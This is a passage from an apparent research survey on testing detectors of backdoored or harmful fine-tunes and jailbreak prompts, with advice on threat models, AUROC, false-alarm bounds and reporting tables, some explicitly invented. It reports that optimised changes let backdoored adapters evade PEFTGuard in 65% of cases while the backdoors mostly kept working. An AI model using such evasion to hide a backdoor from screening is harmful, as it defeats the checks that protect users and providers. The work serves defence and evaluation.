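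Sun and colleagues tested whether attackers could get backdoored adapters past PEFTGuard, their classifier of raw weight updates, by altering the adapters. PEFTGuard caught all of the unaltered adapters, which classified film reviews. Adding random noise never got an adapter past PEFTGuard. When the researchers optimised the changes, the adapters evaded detection in 65% of cases under one setting. The backdoors still worked about 79% of the time on average, compared with 99.9% before, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97.1%.

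Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion significantly degrades the model, which is a considerable drawback for the attacker. This fairly describes their stronger changes, which hid more adapters but usually damaged the model much more. It is less convincing for the setting with 65% evasion, where an ordinary user would have noticed no loss of accuracy.

The backdoor did become less reliable, and the two averages don't show whether the adapters that escaped were the ones with weakened backdoors. But if both averages cover the same adapters, the ones that escaped had an average success rate of at least (0.79 − 0.35) / 0.65, or about 68%. The rate would be that low only if every adapter that PEFTGuard caught kept a perfect backdoor, and many attackers would probably accept even 68%.

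The test assumed a strong attacker who could train another copy of PEFTGuard on the same data with the same settings. A repository could make this harder by keeping its training adapters private, although PADBench is public. It is unknown how much protection this would give, and Pichler and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy.

### Which attacker does a claim cover?

Merrill and Medley showed that an attacker can defeat introspection adapters, which make a fine-tune describe what it has learned, by changing the fine-tune in a way that leaves its behaviour intact. They and the method's designers turned out to have different attackers in mind. Merrill and Medley were considering a company that downloads a fine-tune from an untrusted developer, who controlled the weights until publication. The designers were considering a provider that trains the model itself on a customer's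 data, so the customer never has access to the weights and couldn't make the change.

Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different advice. A repository has to consider this particular attack, which a provider that controls its own training can disregard. *Introspection Adapters* reports successes on unfamiliar behaviours, but these don't show whether the method would still work after an attacker had altered the weights.

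Anyone who claims that a detector works on unseen attacks needs to state whether the attacker supplies training data or finished weights, what the attacker knows about the detector, and whether the attacker can change the fine-tune after learning how the defender will screen it. PEFTGuard's near-perfect accuracy on known backdoors, for example, applies to attackers who don't try to hide their adapters from it.

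## How to report the results

Reporting only an average AUROC can mislead people, even if the test on held-out families was careful. A provider or repository needs to know which attacks the detector would miss and how many honest users it would flag. The table lists what a report should include and why.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each held-out family separately, with the worst result beside the mean | A mean can hide a family that the detector misses completely |
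| AUROC and the detection rate at a threshold set before the test | AUROC measures the ranking but not how many attacks trigger an alarm |
| The false positive rate obtained on new benign tasks | A threshold meant to give 1% may give far more on unfamiliar tasks |
| The result on each family when the detector has trained on it | The difference shows how much of a failure comes from novelty |
| The number of fine-tunes, recipes and families, with intervals that respect them | Repeated tests of the same fine-tune add little evidence |
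| Results from several training runs of the detector | One run may be lucky |
| Expected alarms at a realistic share of harmful fine-tunes | Test sets contain far more attacks than real uploads do |
| Every choice that drew on attack results, and the attacker assumed | Readers can't otherwise tell whether a family was really new |

### What a mean can hide

Pitzalis and colleagues left out each of five adapter types in turn. Z-PEFT's AUROC was at least 0.992 on four of them but 0.263 on AdaLoRA, where the ranking was largely reversed. The mean is 0.85, the same as for a moderately useful detector that scored 0.85 on every type.

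An attacker who reads the full results can choose AdaLoRA, the family with the worst result, so against well-informed attackers the worst result matters more than the mean. But the worst result tends to fall as a tester adds families, so a detector can look worse just because it was tested more thoroughly. Comparing two detectors by their worst results is fair only if both were tested on the same families.

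Pooling all the harmful fine-tunes into one AUROC doesn't solve the problem, because the family with the most fine-tunes then has the most influence.

### The gap between known and unseen attacks

A low score on a held-out attack may mean that the attack is hard to detect even with training examples. Also reporting the detector's score when that attack is in the training set helps rule this out. The table includes this score for Z-PEFT, from the version trained on a mixture of datasets, attacks and adapter types.

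| Attack | AUROC when known | AUROC when held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleBkd | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| InsertSent | 0.983 | 0.936 | 0.047 |
| RIPPLES | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.058 |
| Syntactic | 0.987 | 0.878 | 0.109 |
| Alpaca | 1.000 | 0.635 | 0.365 |
| Mean | 0.994 | 0.878 | 0.116 |

The known scores are all within 0.017 of each other, so they don't predict which attacks will be hard to detect when they are new. The gap also estimates how much a defender would gain by collecting examples of a new attack and retraining. The gain would be large for Alpaca and almost zero for StyleBkd. Detection rates are worth comparing in the same way, using the same benign fine-tunes in both cases.

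### High AUROC with few detections

Suppose a detector scores every attack higher than 94 of 100 benign cases and lower than the other six. Its AUROC is 0.94, but at a threshold that allows five false alarms, it catches none of the attacks because six benign cases score higher than all of them.

Something close to this happened in a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a chat model's internal signals, using four chat models and twelve kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the results of one detector, MTK, on SAA, a jailbreak that adds an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from real users.

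| Chat model | AUROC on SAA | SAA prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% |

On Llama-2, the SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold. Loosening the threshold raised detection from 11.4% to 100% and the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The detector with the higher AUROC can also detect fewer attacks when the threshold is set for a low false-positive rate. On Llama-3, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962 over the twelve jailbreaks, compared with 0.938 for a linear probe. With thresholds meant to give 1% false positives, MTK detected 17.4% of jailbreaks on average and the probe detected 41.6%, the best result for any of the four detectors on any of the chat models.

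These detectors classify prompts rather than whole fine-tunes, but PEFTGuard's results on unseen backdoors suggest that the scores of fine-tunes can bunch up in the same way. Its accuracy was sometimes no better than guessing, even when its AUROC was as high as 0.85. AUROC is still worth reporting because it shows whether a better threshold could help.

Tehabsim and colleagues also found that a single run can be unrepresentative. They ran MTK's released code with 50 random seeds for each chat model. The seed that MTK's developers chose gave the best mean AUROC for three of the four models and the second best for the other. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds, while the mean AUROC changed relatively little.

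Fixing a detector's failure on one attack can worsen its detection of others. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts. Adding examples shaped like SAA to the bank raised detection of that attack on Vicuna from 1.1% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven jailbreaks fell from 56.3% to between 42.1% and 49.2%. Anyone who adds a missed attack to a fine-tune detector's training set should therefore retest the detector on every family.

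### Setting the threshold before the test

One way to set a threshold is to score n benign fine-tunes that the detector hasn't trained on, then flag any new fine-tune that scores above the kth highest of those scores. By the same reasoning as for WeightWatch's bound, a new benign fine-tune from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is k/(n + 1).

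With 400 benign fine-tunes and k = 4, that chance is 1%. With 50, even a threshold at the highest benign score gives a chance of about 2%, so setting a 1% threshold would require guessing how far benign scores extend above the highest one observed.

The calculation fails when new benign fine-tunes come from a different source, so the report needs the false-alarm rate actually obtained. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, the collection of general instructions, to set MTK's threshold so that it would flag 5% of prompts. MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But it also lowered mean detection on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%, which means that much of the original detection rate depended on a threshold that also produced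 the extra false alarms.

If a fine-tune detector aims for a 1% false positive rate but flags 9% of new benign tasks, its makers should report its detection rate as measured at a 9% false positive rate. They can also report what a corrected threshold would have achieved, if they say they set it after seeing the test results. They can't use the number of attacks in the test set to choose that threshold, as Z-PEFT does for its accuracy figures, because no provider or repository knows how many attacks are among the fine-tunes it screens.

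### No false alarms among 50

A detector that flags none of 50 benign fine-tunes may still have a substantial false positive rate. If the true rate is p and the fine-tunes are independent, the chance of seeing no alarms among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

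| Benign fine-tunes, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut from drug safety, dividing 3 by n. For 50 fine-tunes this gives 6%, close to the exact answer.

The weight-space detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues flagged none of the 50 benign adapters tested for each of three base models. For any one of those models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or 580 in 10,000 benign adapters.

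To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 benign fine-tunes without an alarm, but should plan for more, because a detector with a true rate of 0.1% would get through all 299 without an alarm only 74% of the time. A plan that allows one alarm requires 473 fine-tunes, and the same detector would pass it 92% of the time.

Detection rates need intervals too, but the most common formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) for an observed rate p over n attacks, fails on small tests. If a detector catches 20 attacks out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. The Wilson interval here runs from 84% to 100%.

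The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the observed cases, has the same weakness when every case is correct. Paul got a bootstrap interval of 1.00 to 1.00 from 11 test adapters, and rightly says that this doesn't mean the estimate is infinitely precise.

### Twenty audits of the same fine-tune

All these formulas assume independent cases, but repeated audits of the same fine-tune are not independent. The 100 benign audits by Egler and colleagues cover only five fine-tunes. Under the earlier formula for effective numbers, a correlation of 0.5 between audits of the same fine-tune would make the 100 audits equivalent to about 9.5 independent ones. If audits of the same fine-tune always agreed, the 100 would be equivalent to five.

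In an invented example, the auditor audits each of five benign fine-tunes 20 times. It flags one of them in ten audits and never flags the others, so the false positive rate is 10%. Treating the 100 audits as independent gives a standard error of 3 points. If the tester instead computes a rate for each fine-tune, the rates are 50%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and the standard error of their mean is 10 points. The auditor clearly tends to wrongly flag that one fine-tune, but five fine-tunes are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

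*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in tests of language models and recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for correlated errors within a group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Miller also suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. A researcher testing an auditing agent could similarly write "100 audits of 5 fine-tunes".

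Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. In the invented example, Miller's formula gives 8.9 points, less than the 10 from the simple average.

A tester who prefers the bootstrap should resample whole fine-tunes and keep all the audits of each. In the example, a third of the resamples would leave out the only fine-tune with false positives and give a false positive rate of 0%. To support a claim about new families, the tester would have to resample whole families, and few test sets have enough of them.

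### When there are only four attacks

With four held-out attacks, the differences between attacks usually matter more than the number of fine-tunes. Suppose we treat the attacks as random draws from one pool, with roughly normally distributed results. The range that should contain the next attack's result 95% of the time is

mean ± 3.18 × s × √(1 + 1/4),

where s is the standard deviation of the four results and 3.18 is the multiplier for a sample of four.

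The four AG News attacks in the Z-PEFT gap table have held-out AUROCs of 0.998, 0.936, 0.941 and 0.878. Their mean is 0.938 and s is 0.049, so the range runs from 0.76 to the maximum of 1. Alpaca, the fifth attack, scored 0.635, which is below even this wide range, probably because it doesn't come from the same pool as the other four.

Training ten times as many adapters for each attack would give more precise estimates of the four AUROCs but would hardly narrow the range. Only testing more attacks would do that. All five attacks here are backdoors, so a range for new kinds of attack should be even wider.

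Bootstrap intervals have this limit too. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their intervals cover chance variation within the twelve jailbreaks they tested, but not performance on new ones.

### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them harmful, and uses the auditing agent with its reported detection rate of 56.2% and false positive rate of 1%. The agent catches about six harmful jobs and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are right. In general,

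share of alarms that are right = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f),

where h is the share of jobs that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate.

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 2,810 | 50 | 98% |

The last row resembles a balanced test set, where the same detector would look almost free of false alarms. The share of correct alarms on a report's own test set is therefore of very little use to a provider. The report should give d and f, so that readers can enter their own guess for h.

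If ten of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.056% for half the alarms to be right. Egler and colleagues had five benign fine-tunes, but demonstrating a rate that low would take about 5,300 without an alarm.

Whether 100 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the provider blocks every flagged job, it turns away about 100 honest customers to stop six attackers. If a person instead reviews each alarm, and each review takes two hours (an invented figure), the total is about 210 hours, or 38 hours for each harmful job found. A repository that only adds a warning label can tolerate more errors, although people may learn to ignore a label that is wrong 95% of the time.

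A second, more expensive check can reduce the number of false alarms. Egler and colleagues' lead auditor, for example, costs more than $10 per fine-tune, so running it on all 10,000 jobs would cost over $100,000, but running it on only the 106 flagged ones would cost a little over $1,000. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones (these figures are also invented). About five harmful jobs and ten harmless ones would remain flagged, so about a third of the remaining alarms would be correct.

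Those rates have to come from fine-tunes that the first check has already flagged. A lead auditor running on the same model may make the same mistakes, such as treating a protein model's errors as dangerous medical advice. A different kind of check would probably help more. A reviewer could look for harmful answers that the base model refuses to give and try the same prompts on several benign fine-tunes.

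The second check also can't recover the four attacks that the first one missed, and loosening the first threshold would hardly help. Allowing 5% false positives instead of 1% raises the agent's detection rate only from 56.2% to 60.1%, so the provider would investigate about 400 more harmless jobs to catch, on average, 0.4 more harmful ones.

### A sample report for an invented detector

Every number in this example is invented. The detector reads the weights of LoRA adapters for one base model. Its developers set the threshold on 400 benign adapters, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. They held out each of five attack families in turn and used only the other four to choose features and settings. Each family has 50 fine-tunes, from ten recipes with five seeds each. The attackers didn't try to evade detection.

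| Family | AUROC when held out | Detected when held out | Detected when known | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful data | 0.97 | 43 of 50 (86%) | 49 of 50 (98%) | 12 points |
| Identity shifting | 0.93 | 33 of 50 (66%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 28 points |
| Narrow bad advice | 0.91 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 36 points |
| Backdoors | 0.88 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 66 points |
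| Ciphers | 0.41 | 0 of 50 (0%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 94 points |
| Mean | 0.82 | 47% | 94% | 47 points |
| Worst | 0.41 | 0% | 90% | 94 points |

The 95% interval for the mean held-out detection rate is 6% to 89% when each family counts as one observation. Treating the 250 fine-tunes as independent would have narrowed it to 41% to 53%. The detector missed all 50 cipher fine-tunes, but if all five seeds of a recipe behave alike, these amount to only ten independent failures, and the true detection rate for new cipher recipes could be as high as 26%.

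| Benign adapters | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of familiar tasks | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| 30 new tasks, ten adapters each | 300 | 27 (9%), including 8 of 10 for the worst task |
| Public adapters from 300 uploaders, presumed benign | 300 | 21 (7%) |

These counts are for the detector trained on all five families. The five detectors that each left out one family flagged between 8% and 10% of the adapters for new tasks, so their detection rates on the held-out families come with a false positive rate of about 9%. If ten of 10,000 uploads were harmful and the rest resembled the new tasks, a detector with these rates would catch about five of the harmful ones and raise about 900 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 200 would be correct.

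### What each test allows its makers to claim

The first five rows use the invented results. The last three are for tests that the invented report doesn't include.

| Test | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of known recipes | It catches about 94% of new fine-tunes made by recipes it trained on | It detects harmful fine-tunes in general |
| One family held out at a time | It caught between 0% and 86% of the fine-tunes in five families, each new to it | It catches 47% of unseen attacks |
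| New runs of familiar benign tasks | It flags about 1% of benign adapters like those used to set the threshold | Its false positive rate is 1% for everyone |
| New benign tasks | It flagged 9% of the adapters for 30 unfamiliar tasks | No honest user has a much higher risk than 9% |
| Random sample of public adapters | It flags about 7% of current public adapters for this base model | It would do the same for another base model |
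| New triggers or cipher keys | It recognises a known attack after a small change | It recognises new kinds of attack |
| A family kept secret from the makers | It caught a stated share of a family that couldn't have influenced its design | It will do as well on the next family |
| Attackers who try to evade it | Attackers with the stated access and effort evaded it at the stated rate | No attacker could do better |
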